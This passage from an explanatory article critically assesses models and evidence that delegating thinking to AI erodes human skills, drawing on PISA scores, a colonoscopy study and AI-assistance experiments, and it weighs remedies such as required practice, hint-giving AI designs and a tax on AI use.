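| Spatial memory, with satellite navigation | About 30 per cent | 3 years | 0.010 a month |
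| Pilots' awareness of their situation, with autopilot | 38 per cent | 20 years | 0.002 a month |

Each row fits one rate to one number, so the fit cannot fail. The formula is exponential decay, which has no threshold. The 38 per cent is the share of pilots who failed a test, not the amount of skill each pilot lost. The school figure compares students who practised with AI to students who practised without it, so the AI group may never have learned the material it supposedly forgot.

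The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The model fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 with three parameters and an R² of 0.946, so it accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation. All the countries share those parameters, which alone cannot give Indonesia and Finland different scores in 2003, so the fit presumably takes each country's first score as given. If so, much of the 95 per cent reflects lasting differences between countries.

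The measure of delegation is a bigger problem. Park and colleagues used the share of people with internet access, and nearly all the scores date from before the release of ChatGPT. Countries where internet use spread also changed in many other ways. And because the researchers used internet access data as an input, they tested only the equation for skill, not the feedback from lost skill to more delegation that produces the threshold. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

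Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a loop in which people who let AI do their thinking produce poorer writing, AI developers train new models on it, and the models get worse too. They report a critical level of reliance, but at any fixed level of reliance their equations are linear and have a single steady state that is always stable, which rules out the kind of threshold they describe. In the simplest case, human cognition is proportional to (1 − u)/u, where u is reliance on AI, so raising u from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by 4 per cent. Their critical level is the point where a smooth decline is steepest. AI capability also doesn't appear in their equation for human cognition, so the equations leave out the feedback from AI to people. They present the model as conceptual, not as a validated description of society.

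### What should already be visible

Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores. K was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold more than three and a half years ago. The researchers note that test scores may overstate competence at real work, which would put the crossing later.

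Someone who completely delegated a skill to AI in March 2023 would by now have lost about 98 per cent of it at the calibrated colonoscopy rate, and only 9 per cent at the calibrated pilots' rate. Few people delegated anything completely that early, but the heaviest users should now show large losses in skills that fade fast.

School results show no clear break in trend. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that between 2022 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics, and were unchanged in science. Mathematics scores had fallen by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), so their decline slowed as chatbots spread. The reading results are more worrying, because the share of students who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to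 9 per cent. But the OECD also points to longer screen time and less reading for pleasure, and in many countries the decline began before the pandemic.

Comparisons between students are also hard to interpret. Hong (2026) reports in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that 86 per cent of students in OECD countries had used chatbots for schoolwork, and about one in five did so almost daily. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising texts scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, a gap equal to roughly a year of schooling. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes did about as well as non-users. Weaker students may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same gap without any loss of skill.

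The best-known evidence from the workplace comes from a colonoscopy study. Experienced doctors in several centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study included only 19 doctors, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. Nobody has yet repeated the finding in a way that removes these doubts.

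Experiments give firmer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of their 1,222 participants an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes, then took it away without warning. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent in the control group. The earlier fractions experiment found a wider gap, but its rules for excluding participants probably exaggerated it. In a reading experiment, the AI group answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly, against 89 per cent in the control group, and skipped 8 per cent of them, against 1 per cent.

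Fifteen minutes is too short a time for adults to forget fractions, but the participants had missed some practice and probably tried less hard once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower, so people become more inclined to ask again, which is the delegation loop on a small scale. They did not test whether the effect lasts into the next day or builds up over months.

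Other results are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised study in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, and another study that found no later loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but participants chose whether to ask.

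So AI can weaken unaided performance, at least briefly, but none of these studies tested for a threshold. Battu proposes an experiment that would. Researchers would bring groups to the same level of AI use, some after a period of heavy use, and then give them all unfamiliar problems. If only current use mattered, the groups would do equally well. If the groups with past heavy use did worse and retraining removed the gap, that would be evidence of hysteresis.

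### Practice, training and design

Several settings act on these loops, and Battu's equations show how far each would move the threshold:

| Change | Critical AI intensity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Training makes exploring build skill 25 per cent faster (η = 5) | 0.68 |
| People do a fifth of their work without AI | 0.73 |
| AI displaces a third less of people's own exploring (α = 0.40) | 0.88 |

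Required practice has a precedent in aviation, where the American regulator has recommended more manual flying since 2013. Park and colleagues simulated such a rule at K = 0.90:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10 per cent | 0.22 |
| 20 per cent | 0.31 |
| 30 per cent | 0.42 |
| 40 per cent | 0.53 |

They correctly report that the 20 per cent rule preserves 92 per cent more skill than no rule, but people who started at 0.8 still lose more than 60 per cent of their skill. The rule therefore does not preserve most of it, contrary to what the paper's introduction implies. The benefit of practice also grows steadily, with no threshold. In Battu's model, by contrast, skill collapses at an AI intensity of 0.70 without the same rule but settles at 0.62 with it, although at an intensity of 0.80 it collapses either way.

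Subsidised training can be a one-off or continue, like a transfer to a poor household. At an AI intensity of 0.50, a single course that lifts skill above 0.29 has a permanent effect. At 0.59, the gains from any single course eventually fade because no high-skill state exists. Training can also start too late, if nobody is left to teach. *AI as Teammate* (2026) considers restoring the lost practice a straightforward remedy in principle for doctors who once had a skill, but students who never acquired it have nothing to restore. Neither Battu nor Park and colleagues model who would pay for the training.

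Changing the design of AI systems has the best experimental support. In the school mathematics study, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment, AI users who mainly asked for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, about the same as the control group, while those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent. These users chose their own approach, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between randomly assigned groups. In Battu's model, a design that lowered α below 0.35 would remove the threshold at every level of AI use, and a design that led people to explore more than they do alone would make AI use build skill.

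People may not choose such a design. In the same experiment, 61 per cent of the AI users said they mainly asked for answers. Battu argues that people use too much AI because they ignore part of what their skill is worth to others, for instance when they train a colleague. A tax on AI use could correct this, and with the functions Battu uses for illustration, a small change in the tax determines whether the skill survives. Without a tax, users choose the maximum intensity, although about 0.47 would be best for society. A tax of 0.32 per unit of intensity (full use brings a benefit of 1.04) lowers their choice to 0.70, which is still too high to save the skill. A tax of 0.34 keeps their use just below the threshold, and skill settles at about 0.57.

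A government could not use this calculation to set a tax rate, because the functions are invented and the switch happens only if γ is above 1 and users know where the threshold is. The same tax of 0.34 would also come too late for users who have already lost the skill. They have nothing left to protect, so the tax would lower their AI use only to 0.69, and the skill would not return.
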